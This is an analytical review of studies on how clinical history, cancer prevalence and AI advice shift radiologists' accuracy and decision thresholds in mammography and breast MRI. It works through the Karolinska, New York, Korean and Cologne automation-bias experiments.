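Other research mostly agrees with this result. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers read the same tests with and without clinical information. Accuracy improved overall with the information, and no study found a significant fall. In some studies, sensitivity rose without loss of specificity. The gain was smaller in the ten studies that used patients' real histories than in the six that used invented ones, perhaps because researchers write histories that are more informative than a typical referral note. However, Health Imaging's *How does the availability of a thorough clinical history impact radiologists* reports that some studies suggest radiologists benefit from the history, while others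 found that it biased them and raised their false-positive rates.

### Counting the same information twice

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of giving readers the patient's history, since knowing a woman's risk can raise their measured accuracy even when they see nothing new in the image. The doctor who decides about the biopsy usually knows the risk already, so a rating that only repeats it gives the doctor no new information.

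*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) proposes a fairer test and applies it to breast ultrasound. Radiologists read ultrasound scans of women with breast symptoms, with or without seeing the mammogram. By the usual comparison, the area under the ROC curve was 4.6% higher when they saw the mammogram. The researchers then measured how well the mammogram and the ultrasound reading together identified the women with cancer, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know. By this measure, seeing the mammogram made much less difference. An ultrasound reader who has not seen the mammogram gives a more independent second opinion, which someone else can combine with the mammogram afterwards.

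A referring physician who has both a woman's risk information and the radiologist's assessment may count the risk twice if she does not know that the radiologist already took it into account. *When Algorithmic Predictions Use Human-Generated Data* (2019) models this problem and presents an algorithm that corrects for the radiologist's bias by giving the risk information less weight when the average bias is larger. The algorithm can remove the harm completely if the risk information distorts every assessment by the same amount, but can only reduce it if the distortion varies.

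### Three moments to show the risk profile

Mehmet Ayvaci of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues asked when the radiologist should see the patient's risk profile, which includes factors such as age, family history, reproductive history and ethnicity. They compared three protocols: reading the mammogram alone, reading it and then consulting the profile ("unbiased" reading), and consulting the profile while reading ("biased" reading).

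Researchers built a mathematical model, with parameters estimated from clinical data, to simulate how using a patient's risk profile affects mammogram reading. Medical Xpress' *Breast cancer diagnosis, mammography improved by considering patient risk* (2014) reported that using the profile at the best moment, with a suitable statistical weight, would cut false negatives by 3.7% and false positives by 3.23%. Diagnostic Imaging's *When radiologists have risk profiles fewer breast cancers are missed* describes the results as simulated and gives the numbers behind the percentages. False negatives fell from 196.78 to 189.49 per 1,000 women with cancer, and false positives fell from 27,158 to 26,282 per 100,000 women without cancer. AuntMinnie's *Mammo more effective when patient risk is considered* gave 3.22% for false positives and described the result as if radiologists had tried these ways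 of using the profile.

Both percentages are relative reductions. In absolute terms, simulated sensitivity rose from 80.3% to 81.1% and specificity from 72.8% to 73.7%, raising d′ from about 1.46 to 1.51. This gain is small and depends on using the profile well. Ayvaci, Ahsen and colleagues (2017) conclude in the journal version, *Timing the Use of Breast Cancer Risk Information in Biopsy Decision‐Making*, that using the profile can give better results than ignoring it, depending on how much weight it gets and how strongly it biases the reading. They say experiments would have to measure the effect of timing before anyone applied the findings in clinics. Where experiments are not feasible, they suggest hospitals could start by having all radiologists work through the information in the same order.

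The weight is a less simple matter than it sounds. For the conference version in 2014, the team combined the two sources by linear opinion pooling, which takes a weighted average of two probability estimates:

p = w × p(mammogram) + (1 − w) × p(profile)

Suppose a finding would mean a 3% chance of cancer in a woman with an average prior risk of 0.5%, but this woman's prior risk is 2%. By Bayes' rule, her chance of cancer is about 11%. A weighted average of 3% and 2% would fall between the two, so her higher prior risk would pull the estimate below 3% instead of raising it. A model that averages this way can make up for some of the error by moving the cut-off for biopsy. A radiologist who averaged the two figures mentally would underestimate the woman's risk.

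### When cancer is rare

Readers can also change their threshold without knowing anything about the individual patient, because they learn from experience how often cancer turns up. National Academies Press' *Appendix C* makes the general point that radiologists adjust their decision threshold to the context. Psychologists have measured the effect of a target's rarity most closely in visual search, where a person looks for a target among other objects.

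In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In a later series of experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that a change in threshold explained the effect. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, so they miss more and raise fewer false alarms. Volunteers' d′ stayed the same, whereas it would have fallen if inattention had caused the extra misses. Several attempts to persuade volunteers to use a better threshold failed. A short burst of retraining with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and volunteers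 kept the better threshold while searching for rare targets.

In *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert (2010) found that false alarms rose when 98% of simulated luggage X-rays contained a target. In a second experiment, they gradually raised and lowered the share of targets over 1,000 trials. The volunteers' threshold changed with it, but d′ did not. The volunteers also declared bags empty sooner when targets were rare. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that rarity affects both how much evidence people need to call an object a target and how soon they give up looking. In a radiologist, needing more evidence would cause interpretation errors, and giving up sooner would cause overlook errors.

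In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

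This is better evidence about radiologists than the search for tools, because the cancers were the same in both conditions and the first readings were real clinical work. But the special session differed in more than how common cancer was, because no patient was waiting for the result and a false alarm had no consequences. Miss rates alone also can't show whether radiologists' threshold or skill changed, so the claim that they mainly change their threshold relies on the laboratory experiments. Evans and colleagues think it is usually wise to be cautious about reporting very rare events, but that this habit may work badly in screening.

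### The Karolinska mammograms

If an AI program sorts mammograms by risk, one radiologist might read a list with many cancers and another a list with almost none. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists read a list with many cancers, and how they read it with advice from an AI program.

The study used screening mammograms taken from 2010 to 2013 from 758 women at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists read the mammograms for the study. As in Swedish screening, two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either flagged it, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. They did this first without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial program, Lunit's Insight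 MMG, which showed a score from 0 to 100 for the examination and marked suspicious places. A score of 40 or more counted as positive. An earlier study had set this cut-off so that the program's specificity matched that of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

The table compares these readings with the original decisions from 2010 to 2013 and with the program alone. The radiologists' figures are for recall after discussion. As before, d′ and c are calculated from the published counts.

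| Reading | Cancers called positive (of 379) | Healthy women called negative (of 379) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 261 (69%) | 364 (96%) | 2.25 | 0.63 |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers, but would have recalled a third of the healthy women. The radiologists did not know what proportion of the cases were cancers, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised it was high and subconsciously lowered their threshold for recall.

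The threshold loosened, but this can't explain the whole difference, because d′ also fell by almost half. If the study radiologists had matched the original readers' skill and changed only their threshold, they could have found 81% of the cancers with a specificity of about 94% instead of 67%. The bell-curve model may exaggerate the fall in d′, since the curve for cancers is often wider than the curve for healthy women. But the cancer curve would have to be nearly three times as wide for the threshold to explain the whole difference.

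The comparison has more basic problems, because the original decisions were made by other people, years earlier, in real screening. Those readers knew about any earlier biopsies and reported symptoms, whereas the study radiologists had neither this information nor earlier mammograms. Recalling a healthy woman worried her and took up hospital time in real screening, but had no such effect in the study. The original decisions also helped to determine who was counted as having cancer, because a recall in 2011 could lead straight to a diagnosis. If the original readers missed a cancer and it stayed hidden for two years, the woman would be counted as healthy, and a study radiologist who spotted the cancer would be scored as raising a false alarm.

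The discussions after the two readings suggest that the study radiologists were not behaving as they would in a clinic. In the original screening, discussion cleared 20 of the 258 flagged examinations, including 11 of the 17 false alarms. In the study's readings without AI, discussion cleared only 13 of 444, including two of the 126 false alarms, and the other 11 women cleared had cancer.

Nobody in the study read the same mammograms in a list where cancer was rare, so the results are consistent with the prevalence effect that Evans and colleagues found but do not measure it.

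### How the AI moved the readers

The comparison between reading with and without AI is much better controlled, because the same three radiologists read the same mammograms. Before discussion, the readers' combined sensitivity fell from 84% to 78% when they used AI, and their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. The program alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. With AI support, the readers moved about 40% of the way to the program's sensitivity and about 60% of the way to its specificity.

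After discussion, the AI-supported readings spared 71 healthy women a recall. They also missed 39 cancers that the radiologists had found without AI and found 16 that the radiologists had missed without it, a net loss of 23. Most of the loss was in small tumours. The number of invasive cancers detected fell from 134 to 119 for those of 15 mm or less, and from 134 to 128 for larger ones.

Part of this change came from a stricter threshold and part from better discrimination, since d′ rose from 1.33 to 1.75. At the same specificity of 86%, a stricter threshold alone would have cut sensitivity to about 60% instead of 75%. The supported radiologists still separated the two groups less well than the program alone, partly because they added false alarms of their own. They also gave up correct findings despite their medium-to-long experience.

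Nearly all the changes were from positive to negative. The first reader, a role shared by two radiologists, changed 66 of 321 positive readings to negative (21%) and 2 of 437 negative readings to positive. The second reader changed 102 of 251 positives (41%) and 4 of 507 negatives. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe the second reader as more experienced, but elsewhere they report that this reader had over five years of experience in breast imaging and the others over ten, so experience does not clearly explain the difference between readers.

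Almost all the readings that changed from positive to negative had been rated 3 on a five-point scale similar to BI-RADS. The first reader dropped 64 of 215 findings rated 3 and the second dropped 97 of 201, but both rarely dropped a finding rated 4 or 5. They also dropped subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, more often than specks of calcium.

Because reading with AI always came second, practice may have contributed to the results. The radiologists may have remembered some images after six weeks, or realised that they had flagged too many the first time. Practice might also explain part of the fall in average reading time for the two readers together, from 21 to 13 seconds per examination. Two of the three radiologists were authors of the paper, so they knew what the study was about. None of the radiologists had the clinical history, so the study cannot show how readers combine it with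 AI. An experiment with chest X-rays tested this directly.

### What a Bayesian reader would do

An alerting history raises the chance of cancer, so a Bayesian reader would recommend further tests on weaker signs, as she would for a BRCA carrier. Some of the extra tests in Elmore's study may have been reasonable, even though the women turned out to be healthy. Readers would be wrong to lower their threshold further than the history justifies, but the results do not show whether the radiologists did so. Either a lump or an affected relative made a history "alerting", although a lump is much stronger evidence, so we cannot tell whether they gave each the right weight.

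A reader given false information may respond sensibly and still go wrong. In *Biasing influence of mental shortcuts on diagnostic decision making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé gave 27 practising radiologists a random number and told them it was an earlier radiologist's estimate of the probability of cancer. A reader who believes this should give the number some weight, and is anchoring only if she gives it more than a colleague's opinion deserves.

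If the Karolinska radiologists knew how many cancers their list contained, they lowered their recall threshold less than Bayes' rule implies they should have. In the bell-curve model, a scan exactly on the threshold has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′ × c). For the original readers this is about 9.7, so with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, they recalled women whose chance of cancer was above roughly 4.6%. For the study radiologists without AI the ratio is about 0.75, which corresponds to a 43% chance in a list where half the women have cancer. To apply the original 4.6% standard to that list, they would have had to recall about 95% of the healthy women. If they instead believed that cancer was as rare as usual, their threshold was far too loose, at a chance of about 0.4%.

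The list also makes the AI's influence look more harmful than it would be in ordinary screening, because half of the women on it had cancer. Of the positive readings that the radiologists gave up, 38% for the first reader and 31% for the second were cancers. That looks like severe automation bias, and for the women on the list, giving up these readings did more harm than good. A woman whose mammogram the program did not flag had a 24% chance of having cancer in this list, compared with about 0.16% in ordinary screening. At ordinary cancer rates, the readings that the radiologists gave up would have had only about a 0.2–0.3% chance of being cancer, well below the 2% threshold for biopsy. The true figure would probably be higher, because radiologists in ordinary screening flag fewer findings, and more suspicious ones.

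Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish between readers whose threshold drifts towards the AI's and readers who make more mistakes of every kind because they trust wrong output. They think screening programmes might deliberately use the drift, for instance to make radiologists' recall rates more alike. A Bayesian reader would drift only as far as the score is evidence about the woman. If the developer moved the cut-off from 40 to 60 and the scores stayed the same, the reader's judgements should not change. The reader should also adjust only once for a score, even if the AI both uses it to put the woman on a high-risk list and shows it beside the mammogram.

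## AI support for reading breast MRI

A radiologist can use AI while reading a breast MRI, or a hospital can run it afterwards on scans that radiologists have already reported as negative. The second use is meant to find cancers like those counted in the Dutch and Ontario audits, which showed signs on one scan but were diagnosed only later.

### A program that re-checks negative scans

Hirsch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Early detection of breast cancer in MRI using AI*, tested this idea on 3,029 MRIs of 910 women from a cancer centre in New York. Radiologists had put every scan in BI-RADS category 3 or lower, but doctors diagnosed 115 cancers within a year of these scans. The program scores each breast separately, so the researchers divided the scans into 5,128 breast images, 4,965 of breasts that stayed healthy and 163 of breasts that developed cancer. A radiologist with ten years'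 experience reviewed the 163 and excluded 48, leaving the 115 cancers.

The program is a convolutional neural network, a type of AI that learns visual patterns from labelled images. The team first trained it on MRIs of 52,598 breasts, according to Healio's *AI may help detect breast cancer a year earlier than current methods* (2025). It gives each slice a probability of cancer and uses the highest as the breast's score, as ACR explains. The team then retrained it on the negative scans to predict which breasts would have a cancer diagnosis within a year. They split the data into ten parts, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

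The AUC was 0.72, so the program would score a randomly chosen breast that developed cancer above a healthy one 72% of the time. *High-Performance Open-Source AI for Breast Cancer Detection and Localization in MRI* (Hirsch, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.95 for a program that the same group built to find cancer on the current scan. That program detected 83% of cancers at a specificity of 90%. At about the same specificity, the re-checking program detected 30%. Its task is harder, because radiologists have already found the obvious cancers, and some of the others may have been too small to show up or may not have existed yet.

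Hirsch and colleagues also examined whether the program identified the correct location. It identified the region where the cancer later appeared in 66 of the 115 cases (57%). The radiologist, looking back, could see a trace of the cancer in 83 (72%). Both succeeded in 54 cases, only the program in 12, only the radiologist in 29, and neither in 20.

Some of the 12 may be due to chance. *Predicting breast cancer with AI for individual risk-adjusted MRI screening*, a preprint by the same team (Hirsch, Huang and colleagues), describes a larger sample and a slightly different program. That program marked five regions in every breast, and at least one overlapped the later tumour in 7 of the 33 cases where the radiologist saw nothing. With five marks in a breast, some will land near a future tumour by chance.

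*‘Earlier than Early’ Detection of Breast Cancer in Israeli BRCA Mutation Carriers* (Anaby, Shavin and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach, applying AI to consecutive MRIs. The AI correctly classified about 65% of the tumours on an earlier scan, when radiologists had not suspected them. Like Hirsch's AUC, that figure measures the program's performance alone, so it does not show how many of the tumours a radiologist would have acted on after seeing the program's output.

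### Where the 30% figure comes from

The most quoted result from the New York study is that re-reading the 10% of MRIs with the highest scores could raise early detection by up to 30%. That 10% contained 35 of the 115 cancers. The 30% figure therefore measures how well the program ranks breasts. A radiologist would achieve it only by acting on all 35 cancers. In the preprint, Hirsch and colleagues say they assumed the radiologist would accept the program's recommendation.

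The radiologist who looked for visible traces had a different task, described in the preprint as a "directed review" of the breasts that had developed cancer. The radiologist also described each lesion on the scan taken at diagnosis, and the team excluded women without that scan. The review left out healthy breasts, flagged or unflagged, so it is subject to hindsight bias and cannot show how many false alarms a re-read would produce.

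The true gain is probably smaller than 30%, even before allowing for hindsight. In *Can an Emerging AI Model Enhance Early Breast Cancer Detection on MRI?* (Hall, 2024), the program marked the right location in 25 of the 35 flagged cancers. A radiologist rereading the scans who looked only where the program pointed could find at most those 25, or 22% of the 115. Of all the cancers the program located, 82% had left a visible trace. If the same share applies to the 25, she could see about 20 of them, or 18% of the 115. She would also have to find them suspicious enough to act on, and most of the visible traces were smaller than 5 mm.

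Hall also reports a positive predictive value of 6%, meaning that 6% of re-read cases turn out to have cancer. A case here is probably one breast rather than a woman's whole scan. After the exclusions there were 5,080 breasts, so the top 10% is about 508 breasts, and 35 cancers among them is 7%. The top 10% of the 3,029 scans would be 303 scans, and 35 cancers among those is 12%. *Enhancing breast cancer detection with AI for early diagnosis and recurrence prediction*, a review that retells the study, gives 4,965 benign "MRIs". This is probably a count of breasts too, because it is more than the number of MRIs in the study.

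The estimated workload also depends on whether the unit is a breast or a scan. If the 508 flagged breasts were all from different scans, radiologists would have to reopen 17% of all negative scans instead of 10%. If the program always flagged both breasts together, they would reopen about 8%.

Hirsch and colleagues compare their 6% with two benchmarks for radiologists, 4.4% for scans called abnormal and 15% for biopsy recommendations. As Hall quotes them, they argue that if radiologists recalled only half of the re-read cases, they would come close to the biopsy benchmark and detect at least 15% more tumours. But detecting only 15% more would leave them well short of that benchmark, because 17 cancers among 254 recalled breasts is 7%. To reach about 14%, they would have to recall all 35 breasts with cancer and leave out only healthy ones. Nobody has shown that a re-reader can separate cancers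 from healthy breasts that well on scans that another radiologist has already judged negative.

Hirsch acknowledged to Healio that the program would create extra work, since radiologists would have to go over again many suspicious-looking benign cases they had called correctly the first time. He described the program as a "proof-of-concept".

### The flag as a new risk status

A flag from the program is evidence about a woman's cancer risk, much as a BRCA mutation is. In this sample, 115 of 5,080 breasts with a negative scan (2.3%) were diagnosed with cancer within a year. The rate was about 7% for flagged breasts and 1.7% for unflagged ones. The flag has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2.

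A re-reader might notice a small spot that she would normally give a 1% chance of being cancer. Multiplying the odds by 3.2 raises this to about 3%, above the 2% threshold for doing a biopsy instead of waiting. She would be right to change her verdict if the program based its score on something other than the spot, such as the pattern of the surrounding tissue. But if the program gave the breast a high score because of that same spot, she would be counting much of the evidence twice.

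In both cases the radiologist will probably call more findings suspicious in flagged breasts, and the prevalence effect could lower her threshold further. Some of the extra cancers she found would then be due to the lower threshold, which would also lead to more biopsies in healthy women.

The preprint contains one small test of how a radiologist responds to flags. The team took the 16 highest-scoring breasts out of 9,350. The original radiologists had not recommended a biopsy for any of the 16. A breast radiologist reviewed the regions the program had marked and agreed that at least one region in every breast merited a biopsy. Four of the 16 women had cancer at the next screening.

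Four cancers in 16 breasts is a good yield, equal to the 25% that the hospital's radiologists achieve with their own biopsy recommendations, so the radiologist may have been right to agree each time. But the test provides no evidence that she could tell the four breasts with cancer from the 12 healthy ones. It also can't show whether she agreed because the regions looked suspicious or because the program had marked them. The team could have checked this by adding breasts with low scores, marking a region in each, and asking the same question.

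The Norwegian mammogram study found that review conditions can make a large difference to what reviewers report. In an extreme example from *Unbiased review of digital diagnostic images in practice*, one reviewer reported positive findings in 3 of 20 interval-cancer mammograms when they were mixed with normal ones, and in 17 of the same 20 when they were shown without normal ones and with clinical information.

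One group of radiologists could re-read the New York scans, with flagged and unflagged breasts mixed and both the flags and the outcomes hidden. The cancers they found would show what a second look achieves without AI. A second group could read the same mixture with the flags visible. Comparing the two groups' hits and false alarms would show what the flags add and whether they do more than shift the threshold for calling a scan suspicious. Hirsch and colleagues did neither re-read, so the size of the gain from the program is unknown.

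### When AI decides who has an MRI

AI can also change a woman's risk status before her MRI. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial that ACR describes, used AI analysis of screening mammograms to select women for an additional MRI. Radiologists found 64.4 cancers per 1,000 of these MRIs, compared with about 19 per 1,000 in the Dutch high-risk programme.

Of the women whose MRI the radiologists put in category 3, 13% had cancer, although the category is meant for findings with a chance of up to 2%. The higher prior risk could explain part of the difference. There were 64 cancers per 1,000 scans here, compared with 19 in the Dutch programme, so the prior odds were about 3.6 times as high. A lesion with a 2% chance of cancer in the Dutch programme would have a chance of about 7% here, and radiologists who judged these lesions by appearance alone would have underestimated the risk. The 13% may also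 be based on few women, so chance could account for some of the gap. In the trial, women in category 3 had further tests, which limits the harm from such an underestimate.

A low score can mislead readers in the opposite direction. Hirsch's preprint proposes that women with low scores could wait longer for their next scan if a radiologist confirms it. Those in categories 1 and 2 would wait two years instead of one. Of 1,503 breasts below the cut-off, seven had cancer at the next screening. Radiologists could have used the program to postpone 16% of the next year's examinations. Postponing the same number at random would have delayed the diagnosis of 27 cancers instead of seven.

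The researchers say that this keeps the rate of missed cancers acceptable, because seven in 9,350 is below the usual rate of interval cancers, about one in 1,000. But the seven would add to the interval cancers that already occur with yearly screening. The radiologist who confirms the longer wait has just reported the scan as negative, so she has little reason to question a program whose result matches her own.

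### Reading with the software on the screen

Other experiments have tested AI as a direct aid to the radiologist, and the earlier ones used older kinds of software. Lehman and colleagues (2013) tested computer-aided detection by having 20 radiologists read 70 breast MRI cases. With so few cases, the study could detect only fairly large effects.

Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested a newer program. The radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.71 when they read alone to 0.76 when they used the software, a result that *New Frontiers in Breast Cancer Imaging* also reports. With category 3 and above counted as positive, sensitivity rose from 90% to 94% and specificity did not change. The software therefore improved the radiologists' ability to distinguish cancers and did not just loosen their threshold. Their d′ rose by about 0.27 when calculated from the sensitivity figures, or about 0.22 from the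 AUC.

With category 3 as the cut-off, the gain may mean earlier follow-up scans but not earlier biopsies. Evidence that the software leads to earlier biopsies would require a gain at the cut-off between categories 3 and 4.

### Small cancers in five Korean hospitals

The most recent of these experiments, *Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI* (Jung, Lim and colleagues, 2026), concerns small invasive cancers, which can look benign on MRI. The researchers collected scans of 1,721 women from five hospitals in South Korea. Each woman had a single invasive cancer of 2 cm or less that appeared as an enhancing mass. The researchers trained a program on scans from three of the hospitals and tested it on 330 scans from the other two.

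The program was trained to pick out cancers from the surrounding tissue. It was not trained to tell cancers from benign lesions, because the data included too few benign lesions. The data also included no scans of healthy women. The program draws a box around each place it considers suspicious.

Three breast radiologists with 7 to 13 years' experience then read the 76 test scans with cancers of 1 cm or less. They saw only the first images taken after the contrast injection, so they could not assess the later part of the enhancement curve or check T2-weighted images. They knew every scan contained exactly one cancer. Four weeks later they read the same scans with the program's boxes on them.

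The paper reports the results as percentages. The counts in this table follow from them.

| Reader | Cancers found alone (of 76) | Cancers found with AI | False marks alone | False marks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 67 | 62 | 25 | 12 |
| Second radiologist | 67 | 67 | 25 | 13 |
| Third radiologist | 70 | 69 | 26 | 15 |
| Together | 204 (89.5%) | 198 (86.8%) | 76 | 40 |

With AI, the readers made 36 fewer false marks and found six fewer cancers, with the first radiologist accounting for five of the six. Precision, the share of marks that correctly marked a cancer, rose from 72.9% to 83.2%. Jung and colleagues report that none of these changes was statistically significant. Their confidence intervals for precision do not overlap, which would suggest a real difference, but the intervals are too narrow for the number of marks. Intervals that narrow would require thousands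 of marks, and the readers made fewer than 300 in each session.

Fewer false marks and fewer hits together would fit a stricter threshold, as happened with the readers of the Karolinska mammograms. But the drop may instead reflect the study's design, because readers who know that each scan contains one cancer should mark one place. They made 280 marks in 228 readings in the first session, or 1.23 per scan, and 238 in the second, or 1.04 per scan. The program may have helped them choose between two candidates, or they may simply have learned to apply the one-cancer rule better. Either way, the improvement may not carry over to screening, where most scans contain no cancer and should get no marks.

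As in the Karolinska study, the session with AI always came second, so practice could also explain some of the change. Having radiologists read half of the scans first with AI and the other half first without it would have separated the effect of AI from that of practice.

The radiologists' sensitivity is also hard to compare with that of the program alone, because Jung and colleagues counted the two differently. They report a sensitivity of 75.3% for the program and 89.5% for the radiologists on these small cancers. They counted the program's hits by box, with a separate box for every image slice through a tumour, but the radiologists' by whole cancer. A program that marks a tumour on three of its four slices would score 75% by slice, although a radiologist looking through the scan would see that it had found the tumour. The share of cancers that the program missed on every slice was probably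 below a quarter.

The program's false marks are harder to interpret. The paper gives an average of 3.9 per examination for cancers of 1 cm or less, 13.4 for cancers of 1–2 cm, and 17.4 for all cancers. An overall average cannot be higher than the averages of both groups. The figures make sense if the researchers divided each group's false marks by all 330 examinations, because 3.9 and 13.4 add up to 17.3, close to the overall figure. In that case the program made an average of about 17 false marks on each of the 76 scans that the radiologists read, although a single harmless spot could produce several marks by extending over several slices.

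If so, the readers ignored most of what the program showed them, since they made far fewer false marks with it than without it. They may have used the boxes mainly to reject their own doubtful findings, dropping those the program had not marked. This would explain the fall in false marks, but it would also lead them to drop some cancers that the program had missed.

### Newer programs

Developers have continued to improve the programs. At a Society for Breast Imaging conference in 2025, researchers presented one for abbreviated MRI, a short scan with fewer images. In a test on 8,409 examinations, the program's AUC was 93.9%, and in category 3 cases its sensitivity was 92.3% and its specificity 81.6% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

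The category 3 result is the most relevant to radiologists' decisions. An alarm from this program would have a likelihood ratio of about 5, and the absence of an alarm one of about 0.09. For a woman with a 2% chance of cancer, an alarm would raise the chance to about 9%, and no alarm would lower it to about 0.2%. Because the researchers measured these figures within category 3, the figures already account for some of the overlap between what the radiologist and the program see. A radiologist who trusted them would therefore send a woman in category 3 for biopsy after an alarm, but the figures do not show whether radiologists would do so in practice.

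Another program can highlight the abnormal region that led to its result, which might help a radiologist judge whether to believe it. RSNA's *AI tool accurately detects tumors on breast MRI* reports that the highlighted regions matched the tumours a radiologist had outlined, much more closely than those of competing models did. The comparison was with other software, so it does not show whether the highlighting makes radiologists better at rejecting wrong results.

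AI can also influence a reading by changing which images the radiologist gets. *Adaptive breast MRI scanning using AI* compared a program that sorts women into a short or a full MRI protocol with full scans for everyone, using 1,423 examinations of 863 women, 51 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within a year. Shortening half of the examinations made little difference. Sensitivity was 88.2% (45 of 51 cancers) compared with 86.3% (44 of 51) for full scans, and false alarms rose from 255 to 264 among the 1,372 examinations without cancer. In routine use, however, radiologists would soon learn that a full scan means the program found something suspicious, so the length of the scan would alert them to a possible cancer.

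### What happens when the program is wrong

Overall sensitivity can hide a large effect of a program's mistakes. Suppose that the Korean program missed 10 of the 76 cancers, which would account for 30 of the 228 readings. If all six detections that the readers lost were among these 30, their sensitivity for cancers that the program missed would have fallen by 20 percentage points, while their overall sensitivity would have fallen by less than three. Jung and colleagues do not report separate results for the cancers that the program marked and those it missed, so their study cannot show whether the readers followed its mistakes.

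Even separate results would not isolate the program's effect, because radiologists also tend to miss the faint cancers that a program misses. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the output themselves. They show the same cancer to some readers with a correct mark and to others with no mark or a mark on healthy tissue, so that only the mark differs. Neither the New York nor the Korean team did this with breast MRI, but researchers have done it with mammograms, brain scans and chest X-rays.

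## Experiments that showed radiologists wrong AI advice

Researchers in Cologne and Milan gave radiologists wrong advice on mammograms by changing the BI-RADS category that an AI system seemed to suggest. Researchers in Munich used real false alarms from a commercial program on brain scans, and had radiologists read the same scans with and without the false alarms.

### An invented AI in Cologne

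Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what looked like an AI system. The researchers had chosen each suggestion themselves. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which the researchers called a training set, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct category. The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and the group sizes and months of mammography come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

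| Group | Readers | Average experience | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even radiologists with more than ten years of mammography gave the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

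These figures also limit how often the readers can have accepted the suggestions. Readers could give the correct category only by accepting a right suggestion or rejecting a wrong one, so beginners accepted 79.7% of the right suggestions and at most 80.2% of the wrong ones. The true rate for wrong suggestions may be lower, because a reader could reject one and still choose another wrong category. But beginners may have accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, about four times in five, in which case looking at the mammogram did very little to help them decide which suggestions to believe. The very experienced readers accepted 82.3% of the right suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart.

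### What the Cologne scores measure

Dratsch and colleagues counted a rating as correct only if it matched the exact BI-RADS category. This can exaggerate the harm to patients, because not every wrong category changes the next step in a patient's care. A radiologist who puts a category 5 cancer in category 4 does the patient little harm, since she has a biopsy either way, but this error counts the same as putting the cancer in category 2.

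The size of the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% depends on which categories the researchers swapped and how far apart they were, so it does not mean that 60 in 100 women would have had the wrong care. Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold between categories 3 and 4 would measure the harm more directly.

The experiment also had no readings without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The gap between the last two columns of the table therefore combines the gain from right suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. If beginners would have given the correct category half the time on their own, right suggestions raised their score by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have been right 70% of the time, right suggestions raised their score by only about 10 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 50.

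Right suggestions probably helped the beginners a good deal. When the suggestion was right, people who had read mammograms for five months did almost as well as specialists who had read them for over ten years. The benefit of right advice may therefore account for more points of the beginners' 60-point gap than of the specialists' 37-point gap. If so, experience protects readers from wrong advice less than the table suggests.

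### Ten right answers, then 12 wrong ones

The training set gave readers a reason to trust the system, which got all ten cases right. Someone who knew nothing else about it could reasonably estimate its accuracy at about 92% by Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, giving 11 out of 12. In the next 40 cases, the system was right only 70% of the time.

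Whether a reader should defer to the system when she disagrees with it depends on her own accuracy as well as the system's. Suppose that she would be right on 60% of mammograms alone, and that she and the system make mistakes independently. If the system is right 92% of the time, the chance that it is right and she is wrong is 0.92 × 0.40, or 0.37, and the chance that she is right and it is wrong is 0.08 × 0.60, or 0.05, so she should defer. At the system's true accuracy of 70%, the chances are 0.28 and 0.18, so she should still usually defer.

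A reader who is right on 90% of mammograms alone has a slight reason to follow the system if she believes it is right 92% of the time. The chance that only the system is right is then 0.09, and the chance that only she is right is 0.07. At the system's true accuracy, these chances are 0.07 and 0.27, and she should trust herself. On this reasoning, the training set misled the specialists most. The beginners might have been right to follow the system even if they had known how often it was wrong, but they lacked the skill to recognise the cases in which to reject it.

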